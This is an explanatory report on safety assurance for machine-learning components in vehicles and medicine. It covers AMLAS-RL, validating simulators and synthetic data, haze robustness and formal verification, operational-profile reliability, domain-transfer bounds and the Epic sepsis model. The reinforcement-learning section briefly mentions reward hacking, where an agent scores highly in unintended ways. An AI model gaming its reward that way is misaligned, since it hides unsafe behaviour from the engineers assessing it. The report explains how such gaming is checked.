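In *reinforcement learning*, a model (the agent) learns by trying actions and receiving a reward, a score that its designers define. Developers usually train such agents in simulators because trial and error with a real vehicle would cause real collisions. Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped their robot considerably. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning in simulation without domain randomisation raised the real-world success rate from 5.6% to 33.4%, and adding randomisation raised it to 42.8%.

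AMLAS is meant for supervised learning, in which a team can inspect its data before training. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. The first of the six stages, scoping, stays the same. In the second, engineers write requirements for whole sequences of actions, because it is hard to say whether a single action is safe. If the agent fully controls a vehicle, its requirements can be the same as the vehicle's. In the data stage, which changes most, the team replaces data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan that the developers can't see.

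When an agent learns entirely in simulation, the safety case needs the evidence about the simulator that it would otherwise need about the data. The simulated physics must be accurate, and the simulated sensors must give the same readings as real ones. Engineers must first describe the operating domain. The simulated situations must then cover it, and training must revisit the important ones often enough. The reward function also needs scrutiny, because an agent can score highly in ways nobody intended, which is known as *reward hacking*. Developers therefore record the reward function and the reasons for their design choices, and verifiers measure outcomes such as collisions directly.

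Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The agent earns a reward for approaching the goal and receives a large penalty for a collision and a small one for each step in an unsafe zone. All the objects had random positions during training. The verification team tested the vehicle from random starting positions and then from positions close to the obstacle.

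| Requirement | Random starts (500 trials) | Starts near the obstacle (250 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collides in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to meet every requirement from random starts but failed two near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage to revise the plans. The evidence for some of these results is weak. The 60.8% result from 500 trials has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and the 57.6% result from 250 trials has one of about 3.1, so neither the pass nor the failure on the first requirement is clear. The second requirement sets a limit for every mission, but missions averaging 15.5 steps could include many above 20.

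The published formulas also contain two errors. As printed, the reward function adds 10 points for a collision, and the formal check for reaching the goal refers to the collision state. The results suggest that the software used the intended versions. In a real project, either error could invalidate the safety case, so it is worth having someone independent check the reward and the formal properties.

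Imrie and colleagues run their demonstration entirely in simulation and assume that the simulator represents the vehicle's world perfectly. The demonstration therefore does not settle how to show that a simulator is accurate enough. They plan to use a physical robot next.

### Is it the fog or the generator?

In their 2019 survey, Ashmore and colleagues listed two open problems with simulated training data. The first is to show that the data suit the operating context rather than the quirks of a particular simulation. The second is to collect enough evidence that a complex simulation is accurate.

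Synthetic images need more than a realistic appearance, as the comparison of the two kinds of synthetic fog showed. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for aircraft landings, separates several questions that people often confuse. Simulated images can resemble real ones as a group while individual images fail to match their intended condition, for example if "medium fog" looks like light haze. Even with good images, an algorithm's performance in simulation may not predict its performance in reality, which is the most important question for safety.

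The most direct test of synthetic data is to train a model on it and test the model on real data from the condition in question. The result is informative only when compared with that of a model trained on real data. In *MorphGen* (2025), a classifier of microscope images of cells reached 54% accuracy on real images after training only on synthetic ones, 67.7% after training on real ones and 71.2% after training on both. The synthetic images contained useful information but could not replace the real ones.

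Engineers can also test the same trained detector on matching real and synthetic images and compare its errors in each condition. For example, a detector might miss 2% of signs in clear weather in both sets, but 10% in synthetic fog and 30% in real fog. If fog makes up 1% of each set, the overall miss rates are 2.08% and 2.28%, so the simulator looks accurate overall even though its fog is far too easy for the detector. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) provides some of the results needed for this kind of comparison. It tests detectors trained on synthetic weather in seven real conditions, including fog, sleet and heavy snow, and reports the results for each separately.

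A team with several image generators can train a detector on all but one and test it on the one left out, as Bougacha and colleagues do with their five sources of runway images. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the detector relies on quirks of the generators it was trained on. A small drop is weaker evidence that the detector will work elsewhere, because the generators may all leave out the same conditions. For example, all five sources in *LARD 2.0* show the runways in good weather.

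Engineers can check the simulated sensor without training any model by photographing a known object at a known distance, reproducing the scene in the simulator, and comparing sharpness, noise, glare and low-light behaviour. Where a system combines several sensors, their simulated readings must also be consistent. In *PASS*, the simulated cameras and motion sensors use the same flight path and clock. Otherwise, their readings could imply different aircraft positions in a way that real sensor readings would not.

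Most of these tests need real data from the dangerous condition or a similar one, so synthetic data reduce the need for such recordings but don't eliminate it. A team can check its thousands of synthetic foggy images only against the real foggy recordings it kept out of training. For a tornado or an elephant, it may have no matching recordings. The team can still validate parts of the simulation, such as the lidar's response to other large animals, but it should then make weaker claims in the safety case.

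## How is robustness to real conditions measured?

Engineers can use an image editor to add fog of any density to a photograph and measure how much fog a trained detector withstands. Most robustness research instead measures how much an image's pixels can change before the model's answer changes.

### Why a small change to every pixel is not fog

Researchers usually define robustness by a distance between images. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the *L∞ distance* between two images is the largest difference at any one pixel. A model is robust within radius r of an image if it gives the same answer for every image at distance r or less. These images form a "ball" around the original. A common radius for small photographs is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

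This definition suits defence against attackers, who can alter pixels as they like, and models whose inputs are physical quantities. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *DeepCert* that a small change in the input to a collision-avoidance system, for instance, is a small change in an aircraft's speed or course. But moderate white haze can change a black pixel by half the brightness range, far more than 3%.

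A larger ball doesn't help. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so a ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the uniformly mid-grey picture. The balls around a 30 km/h sign and a 50 km/h sign both contain it. No model can label it correctly for both signs, so every model fails at this radius, including one that reads signs perfectly in haze.

Camera movement causes a similar problem. If the image shifts by one pixel, a point on the edge of a sign can turn from black to white, although a driver would notice nothing. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a ball large enough to include such images ignores the geometry that produced them, so it also includes far too many other images.

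### Measuring haze with DeepCert

DeepCert replaces the ball with a formula for each condition and a level ε between 0 and 1. For haze, each pixel x becomes

x′ = (1 − ε) × x + ε × C,

where C is the colour of the haze. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a solid block of colour. Two other formulas stretch the contrast, so that bright areas get brighter and dark ones darker, and blur the image.

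Paterson and colleagues use ε only as a stand-in for haze density, so a team has to convert it into visibility to compare it with an ODD. The haze formula matches the fog formula from the previous section when everything in the image is equally far away, which is roughly true of a cropped image of one sign. In that case, ε = 1 − e^(−3d/V) for a sign at distance d and visibility V. For a sign 80 metres away, ε = 0.7 corresponds to a visibility of about 200 metres.

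DeepCert searches for the level at which the model fails on each image:

1. It checks that the model classifies the unaltered image correctly.
2. It adds haze at level 0.5, the middle of the range.
3. If the answer is still correct, it continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half.
4. It keeps halving the range until the remaining interval is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine halvings.

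The thresholds for all the test images together give a curve of accuracy against haze.

The team trained six models to recognise seven speed limits in German traffic-sign images. The best two, 3A and 3B, scored 0.988 and 0.984 on unaltered images, but 3B was more accurate above a haze level of about 0.7. A developer who looked only at the scores on unaltered images would choose 3A, even for a car that has to drive in dense haze. Among the four simpler models, 2A scored best on unaltered images, but others overtook it with even a little haze. Rankings also changed between conditions, with 2B withstanding haze relatively well but doing poorly when the contrast changed.

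In the curves for 3A and 3B, one speed limit seemed almost unaffected by haze only because both models assign a solid block of colour to that class. A car using either model would read any sign completely hidden by haze as that speed limit.

The thresholds for single images can guide data collection. Model 3B misclassified some signs of one class at low levels of haze, but 3A did not. Paterson and colleagues suggest looking for features these images share and retraining with more examples.

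The team also compared haze with the usual pixel measure, using the two smallest models. The table shows the smallest change that caused an error in four selected images.

| Image | Pixel change: 1A | Pixel change: 1B | Haze: 1A | Haze: 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |

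On image 4, model 1B withstands three times the pixel change that 1A does, but less haze. On image 114, the two models withstand the same measured pixel change, but 1A withstands twice as much haze. The factor of three is rough because the search has a resolution of only 0.002. All the pixel changes are tiny, at most about 2.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

A threshold can also lead a team to change a requirement. Suppose a detector is good enough up to a haze level of 0.7, and the ODD allows visibility as low as 100 metres. At that visibility, a sign 80 metres away has a haze level of 0.91, so the detector fails the requirement. The team can train with more foggy images or look for a model that does better in dense haze. It can also require detection only from 40 metres in such fog, where the haze level is 0.70. The car would then have to slow down. On the slippery road from the earlier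 braking example, with the same two thirds of a second to recognise the sign, it could travel at no more than about 13.6 m/s (30 mph).

The formula assumes uniform haze, but real haze may be uneven. In the previous section's detector experiment, synthetic fog was a poor guide to real fog, so a team should check important thresholds on real photographs.

### One truck, two thresholds

DeepCert's search assumes that a model which copes with one level of haze also copes with every lower level. *Formal verification* does not need this assumption, because it uses mathematical proof to cover a whole range at once. Paterson and colleagues gave a verification tool called Marabou four conditions:

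- the outputs are those the model computes from the image;
- the haze level ε lies between 0 and a chosen limit p;
- every pixel follows the haze formula;
- some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one.

If Marabou proves that nothing satisfies all four conditions, no haze level up to p can cause an error on that image. Otherwise, it returns a haze level that causes one. The calculation is manageable because, for a fixed photograph, each pixel's value changes linearly with ε.

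The team applied this to 30 traffic-sign images with each of the two smallest models, and the proofs gave the same thresholds as the search every time. In a second study, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the two methods differed on a picture of a truck. The search reported a failure at 0.365, while Marabou found one at 0.0723. The model classified the truck as a car at levels from about 0.07 to 0.15, as a truck again at 0.18, and as a bird at 0.365. The search had tried 0.5, where the model was wrong, and then 0.25, where it was right, so it never tested levels below 0.25.

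Testing at every multiple of 0.05 would have caught this error with little effort. A narrower gap could still lie between the test levels, and only a proof can rule that out.

### What verification tools can prove in 2026

Verification tools can now check much larger networks, though mostly against small pixel changes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. The test problems included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.8 million, and a simplified version of the YOLO object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. The YOLO detector passes if at least one box still identifies the object, a much weaker requirement than the one for the stop-sign detector.

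Tools may be able to prove little about a large network even if the competition includes it. One set of problems used classifiers of small photographs trained to make proofs easier. The best classifier for changes of up to 2/255 was right on 83.5% of unaltered test images, and a tool could prove that its answer stayed right under such changes for 66.0% of the test images. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Of 60,000 checks on six such models, 2,994 were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

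The tools also make mistakes. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, made one such error in more than 3,000 problems, and an early version of a new tool made 955. A safety case that relies on a proof therefore also needs evidence that the tool is reliable. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that others can check.

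A few of the problems involve real-world changes, but on a small scale. One concerns handwritten digits that a generative model has slanted. Another covers camera movements in a room, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Other researchers have put a model of the condition in front of the network and verified the two together. Blur is harder to verify than haze because pixel values do not change linearly as the blur widens. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, therefore uses a small network that approximates the sensor manufacturer's blur formula. This network takes the target's position, its brightness and the blur width, and produces a 5-by-5-pixel patch for the detector. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers motion blur and brightness between 50% and 150% of the original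 for networks that steer a car, and each check takes less than a second.

Using a learnt model of a condition adds uncertainty. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that a robustness guarantee based on such a model is only as good as the network that describes the change. For example, if the network's "heavy rain" looks like drizzle, the guarantee applies only to drizzle.

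Durand and colleagues use geometry instead of a learnt model. When a camera moves, simple equations give the position of each point of a flat object, such as a sign or a runway, in the new image. Their method computes linear upper and lower bounds on the brightness of every pixel over the whole range of movement and passes these bounds to a verifier.

For handwritten digits, the tool certified 76% of images when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. It certified no traffic-sign images for any of the six movements tested, each up to 5° or 1 metre, and many checks ran out of time. For a classifier that indicates to pilots whether the runway is visible, it certified 16% of images for shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°, whereas the ODD for landings in the previous section allows up to 30° of roll.

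A missing certificate does not prove that the model fails, because the check may have run out of time or the limits may have included images that no camera would record. But the runway classifier was not trained for robustness, and Durand and colleagues see such training as the next step.

### Rain, glare and both together

The measurements so far change one condition at a time. The 2019 survey listed separating the effects of several disturbances as an open problem, and an invented example shows why it matters. A stop-sign detector has the following accuracy:

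| | No glare | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| No rain | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Rain | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Rain alone costs 4 percentage points and glare alone costs 5. Adding the two losses would predict an accuracy of 0.89 in both, but the actual figure is 0.70. The difference is the *interaction*:

0.70 − 0.94 − 0.93 + 0.98 = −0.19.

The combination does extra harm whether the effect is measured in percentage points or in odds. If each condition divides the odds of finding a sign by a fixed factor, the prediction for both together is 0.81, still well above the actual 0.70.

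A *factorial test* measures accuracy in every combination of conditions. A team that tested rain and glare only separately would consider both minor and could miss a larger combined effect. If a team relied on recorded drives and most of the rain fell at night, its accuracy "in rain" would include the effect of darkness. A factorial test separates the effects of rain and darkness by changing one while holding the other conditions fixed.

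Even a factorial test can't determine how much of the 28-point loss is due to rain, because the answer depends on which condition is added first. If rain is added first, performance falls 4 points, and glare then lowers it by another 24. If glare is added first, it accounts for 5 points and rain for 23. The test does show that the team needs training images of low sun in the rain. More images of rain alone or glare alone may not help. Adding the two effects to a photograph independently may not be enough either, because a wet road reflects the sun. The team may also need a separate requirement for the combination.

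The number of tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. If each of k conditions is either present or absent, there are 2^k combinations: 8 for three conditions, 64 for six and 1,024 for ten. The stop-sign detector's robustness requirement, as noted earlier, has 1,728. Small interactions also take many images to detect. With 500 independent signs in each cell of the table, the interaction has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so a 19-point interaction would be obvious but a 5-point one could be due to chance.

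Engineers can test only some of the combinations, but they lose information by doing so. Suppose they add darkness as a third condition and test four of the eight combinations: clear daylight, rain with glare, rain with darkness, and glare with darkness. They then can't separate the effect of rain from any interaction between glare and darkness. It seems sensible to test every combination on synthetic images, where each extra test takes little work, and then check the worst ones on real recordings.

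### Weighting failures by the operational profile

Factorial tests show where a model is weak, but not how often it will fail in use. An earlier section answered that question by weighting the failure rate in each named condition by its frequency. Researchers at the University of Liverpool apply the same idea to regions of the input space so small that nobody has to name them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the space into m cells and calculate

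λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ, summed from i = 1 to i = m.

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong, and λ is the probability of an error on a random input.

Their main example classifies points in a square into two groups, in four steps:

1. They measure the smallest distance between two points with different labels, 0.004013, and choose slightly smaller cells, with sides of 0.004. Each cell should then have a single correct label. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
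2. They estimate the operational profile by placing a small bell curve on every data point and adding the curves.
3. They draw random points in each cell and count the errors. If a cell has no labelled data, the majority of the model's own answers there serves as the correct label.
4. They combine the cells and calculate an upper limit for λ.

The estimate of λ was 0.0049, with an upper limit of 0.0049 at 97.5% confidence. This limit looks too tight. It follows from the published figures only if the column labelled as variances contains standard deviations. If the label is correct, the limit should be about 0.0088.

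The model's error on ordinary test data was also much higher, at 0.018. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data follow the operational profile, in which case the test error estimates the same quantity as λ. They attribute the lower λ to the model's robustness. But the third step may also miss errors, because if a model is wrong throughout an unlabelled cell, its wrong predictions decide the cell's label.

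Images have far too many dimensions for this procedure. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and splitting each into two ranges would give more than 10⁹⁰⁰ cells. The team therefore used another network to compress the images to 8 or 16 numbers and examined only the most probable cells. For a set of small photographs, it examined 23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each, which took about 43 hours of computing. The estimated error rate was 0.234, compared with 0.085 on the ordinary test. The estimate includes errors caused by random pixel noise around each image. The method assumes that all such noise within a cell is equally likely, which may not hold for real variation in light or weather.

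Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method to object detectors on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot. They pick a random sample of recorded images, measure the error rate λᵢ in a small region around each, and average the results with weights wᵢ taken from the operational profile:

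λ = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This avoids the rapid growth in the number of cells, but it can count common conditions twice. Suppose 10% of the recorded images show fog, the same share as in real use, and clear and foggy images fill equally large parts of the compressed space. Among 100 sampled images, the 90 clear ones get a weight of 0.9 each and the 10 foggy ones a weight of 0.1 each. Fog then contributes 1 out of a total weight of 82, or 1.2%, instead of 10%. The weights are appropriate for data that cover all conditions evenly, but a plain average is better if the data already match the proportions in real use.

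The method can still guide training. Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to provoke errors. Adversarial training made the underwater vehicle's detector more reliable by their measure. The wheeled robot's detector had to recognise five traffic signs, and its mean average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. The reliability results suggested that this loss of precision could outweigh the gain in robustness. A team that measured only robustness to pixel changes could have accepted the worse detector.

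The products Opᵢ × λᵢ also show which regions contribute most to the failures, so they suggest where to collect more data. Dong and colleagues assess only whether the detector names an object correctly. They leave the object's position, detection timing, and tracking over several frames to later work.

### Looking for failures that users will meet

Testers usually search for *adversarial examples*, slightly altered inputs that a model gets wrong, wherever they are easiest to find. Many of these would hardly ever occur in use. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes looking for *operational adversarial examples*, which have a relatively high chance of occurring in operation. The paper excludes deliberate attacks, which are hard to describe with a probability.

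In a 1984 study of conventional software, about a third of the faults would each have taken around 5,000 years of normal use to appear. Finding and fixing such faults uses up the testing budget and barely improves reliability.

The paper proposes that a team first estimate the operational profile and assemble data that follow it. The team then picks starting images that are both common in use and likely to cause errors, and alters them in natural-looking ways until the model fails. It retrains the model on these failures, reassesses its reliability, and repeats everything after the first step until the model is good enough. The paper describes this design but doesn't test it. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) tested a related method, which chooses starting images by how common their features are and how easily the model fails near them. This method found more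 failures from barely visible changes than methods that ignore the distribution of inputs, and improved the models' robustness more.

The 5,000-year argument depends on how many copies of the software are in use. In a fleet of a million cars, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of driving would appear about 200 times a year. That would not be negligible if each appearance meant a missed stop sign at a fast junction. Testers should rank failures by likely harm as well as frequency, and calculate the frequency across the whole fleet.

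## When can a model or its safety evidence be reused in another context?

Most teams train a detector by transfer learning, which means they start from an existing model's parameters and continue training on data for the new task. The early layers of an image network respond to edges, colours and simple shapes, which are useful for many tasks, so developers often keep those layers and retrain only the last ones. This takes less computing time and fewer new images than training from scratch.

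A team may also want to reuse evidence about the old model, such as its test results. This is riskier than reusing the model's parameters, because a team that relies on evidence that no longer applies can pass an unsafe model without realizing it. Unsuitable starting parameters usually lead to slow training or a poor score, which the team will notice.

### From a truck to a car

For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from a perception network used in an autonomous truck. The vehicles differ, but their driving scenes contain similar features, so the truck network's parameters should be close to the ones the car needs. The developers record this reasoning in a log.

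The argument supports reusing the parameters but not the truck's test results. A truck's camera is probably mounted higher, so it captures signs from a different angle. If the truck worked mainly on motorways, its tests may include hardly any stop signs. The truck's stopping distance also differs from the car's, so a detection range that was adequate for the truck may not be adequate for the car.

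Reused data raise similar questions, and AMLAS requires a separate argument that the data suit the new context. The stop signs in the German images described earlier are the same red octagons used in Britain, but a red circle around the number 50 means 50 km/h in Germany and 50 mph, about 80 km/h, in Britain. One model can serve both countries if the labels record the printed number, but another part of the car must then determine which country it is in. If the labels record the limit in km/h, no model can be right in both countries from the sign alone.

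The outline of a safety case is the easiest part to reuse. AMLAS provides argument templates with blanks for the component, the system, its environment and its safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. A team that moves from the truck to the car has to fill in every blank again and check whether the old evidence still supports the new claims.

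### A bound on the error in a new context

How similar must two contexts be? The best-known mathematical answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model that answers yes or no, and leaving aside the uncertainty from limited samples,

error in the new context ≤ error in the old context + ½d + λ.

The term d measures the difference between the contexts. Two models from the family the developers are considering, such as all networks of one design, may disagree with each other more often in one context than in the other. The largest such gap for any pair, doubled, is d. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single model in the family has over both contexts.

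The proof takes three steps. Let h be the trained model and h* the best shared model.

1. In the new context, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as h and h* disagree.
2. They disagree in the new context at most ½d more often than in the old one.
3. In the old context, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives h's error in the old context, ½d, and h*'s errors in both contexts, which together make λ.

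In the speed-limit example, suppose a model must decide whether a sign permits more than 60 km/h, and a fifth of the images in each country show a "50" sign. Every model is wrong about that sign in one country or the other, so λ is at least 20%, and collecting more German images can't reduce it.

To estimate d, developers can train a classifier to tell unlabelled old inputs from new ones, like the one described earlier for importance weights. If it misclassifies a share e₁ of the old inputs and e₂ of the new ones, then ½d is roughly 1 − (e₁ + e₂). This gives zero for a classifier that does no better than a coin toss, and 10% for one that is wrong 45% of the time on each set. If ½d is 10%, the old error is 2% and λ is 3%, for example, the error in the new context could be as high as 15%.

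Labelled examples from the new context reduce the penalty. If developers give the error on those examples a weight α in training and the error on the old data a weight 1 − α, the penalty for the difference between the contexts shrinks to (1 − α) × (½d + λ). With α = 0.8, it falls from 13 percentage points to 2.6. But the result then depends heavily on the new examples, and there may be only a few hundred of them, so the best α depends on how many there are. This training only makes the difference between the contexts count for less. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), which deals with fitting general robot models to one particular machine, points out that the contexts remain exactly as different as before.

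### Why the bound rarely gives a safety figure

Calculating λ requires labels from the new context, and a team with enough of them can measure its model's error directly. Unlabelled data cannot replace them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that two new contexts can contain the same inputs with different correct answers. A team without labels would train the same model for both, and it would fail in at least one.

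The estimate of d is also a problem. In the X-ray studies described earlier, a network could tell which of two hospital systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. This makes ½d close to 1, so the bound allows an error of nearly 100%, even for a pneumonia model that ignores every trace of the hospital. A low estimate is not reassuring either, because a better classifier might have found a difference that the one used for the estimate missed.

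Uncertainty from limited samples also adds to the bound, and it grows with the complexity of the models. If, for illustration, the VC dimension (the measure of complexity introduced earlier) is one million and there are a million unlabelled images from each context, Ben-David and colleagues' formula adds about 21 to the bound. Any total above 1 is useless, because a model's error rate can't exceed 100%.

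Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds of this kind and found that none of the original papers had computed the full value of its bound. They calculated four bounds on handwritten digits and on chest X-rays from two large collections, and all four exceeded 100%.

Some bounds became informative after a change of method. These bounds depend on how far training moves the parameters from a starting point, which must be chosen without the data used to calculate the bound. Breitholtz and Johansson trained briefly on one part of the data to get a better starting point, then calculated the bound on the rest. But they had built both tasks to be favourable. They mixed the two X-ray collections so that every kind of image in the new context also occurred in the old one. They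 also assumed that similar images had the same labels, which a hospital can't confirm without labels, and treated the importance weights as known exactly. The guarantee also covers the average over a collection of slightly altered models, so it does not strictly apply to the one model a hospital would install.

Researchers are still trying to replace the terms that nobody can estimate. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) traces part of the problem to inputs that occur in only one context, because a difference in labelling has no clear meaning for them. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a benchmark that developers can express without labels from the new context. Neither approach supplies the missing labels, so a guarantee about the true error still needs an assumption about them.

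*Testable learning* is a more promising idea for safety. The algorithm receives labelled data from the old context and unlabelled data from the new one, and must either return a model with low error or reject the new context. This approach also needs some link between the labels in the two contexts, but even a rejection is useful, because the team then knows it needs to collect labels.

### Which cities are alike?

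Companies that run driverless cars still mostly expand city by city, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), because road layouts, traffic rules and the behaviour of other drivers vary. They usually record human driving in each new city and retrain the model, which is slow and expensive.

Geographic distance is a poor guide to how similar two operating contexts are. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance, notes that downtown Phoenix is more like downtown Austin than its own suburbs in its street grid, density of traffic lights and pedestrian habits. Comparing places on a hand-made list of features is also unreliable, because the result depends on how each feature is scaled. The study instead learns a measure of similarity from data and uses it to let claims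 in one city inform the estimate for another. Such a measure is specific to its purpose, since two cities with similar insurance claims may have quite different amounts of fog.

Christensen and colleagues present a method for deriving an ODD from recorded data and formally define similarity between two ODDs. They leave to future work how to connect the method's thresholds to safety requirements. Without that connection, engineers can rank contexts by similarity but can't determine which are close enough for a model or its safety evidence to be reused.

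Direct tests are easier to interpret, though their summary figures can overstate how well a model transfers. *Ozone* (2026) reports on a traffic-safety model trained on two cities and tested on a third. For classifying types of traffic conflict, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.83 in the new city, compared with 0.91 within a city. For predicting crash risk, its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.86. *Ozone* describes these as transfer efficiencies of 91% and 92%. But the shortfall from a perfect F1 score nearly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.17, and the crash model kept only about 81% of its advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5.

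Evidence from the old city can still support some confidence in the new one, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a cautious way to calculate how much. Engineers state how confident they are that the car will be no less reliable in the new context than in the old one, and the method assumes the worst about everything they have not stated. The benefit of old evidence levels off. In a simplified case, if engineers are 90% sure that the car will be no less reliable in the new city and assume nothing about the other 10%, even a perfect record in the old city supports only 90% confidence in the new one. Any further confidence has to come from driving in the new city. Engineers also have to justify the 90%, and the paper suggests they could base it on a measure of how well the driving scenarios represent the new context.

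### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case comes from medicine. In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that gives every hospital patient a sepsis score, updated every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, using 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reported an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in the vendor's fact sheet. At the tested alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged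 stays involved sepsis.

Both figures could be correct. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a member of the Michigan team said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The team considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning. In terms of the bound, the two analyses used different labels, so a low error under one gave little assurance of a low error under the other. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by reproducing their suspicion.

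External tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Across nine hospitals, the model performed worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

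Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how this version learns from a clinical definition of sepsis and how each hospital can train it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems that had each tuned it locally. They set the threshold at each site to detect 60% of sepsis cases.

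| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. No site tested the model without local tuning, so the tuning's share of the gain is unknown.

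Even after tuning, the thresholds ranged from 14 to 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have found fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that differences between the hospitals' patients explain part of the variation. Sepsis that begins before admission is probably easier to predict, and 72% of Emory's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% of Michigan's.

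How well the model works also depends on hospital routine. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they are counted as missed, the model finds only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory at the chosen thresholds. A hospital could find more cases by running blood tests faster, without changing the software.

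In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Test at every site, or build a more general model?

Wong and colleagues conclude that each health system should validate the model on its own patients. The health-industry journalist Vaidya quotes a spokesperson for Epic, the vendor, as saying that local validation and customisation are consistent with the company's guidance to customers.

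Validation at every site requires many cases, however, and small hospitals may struggle to collect enough. To estimate a detection rate of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases. If 1.8% of visits involve sepsis, as at MetroHealth, that means more than 20,000 visits. A hospital with 10,000 visits a year would need about two years, and its patients or routines might change in the meantime.

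A model that works almost anywhere would therefore be very useful. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that this is possible. They tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, in the emergency departments of a community health system. Across 205,005 visits, the AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites.

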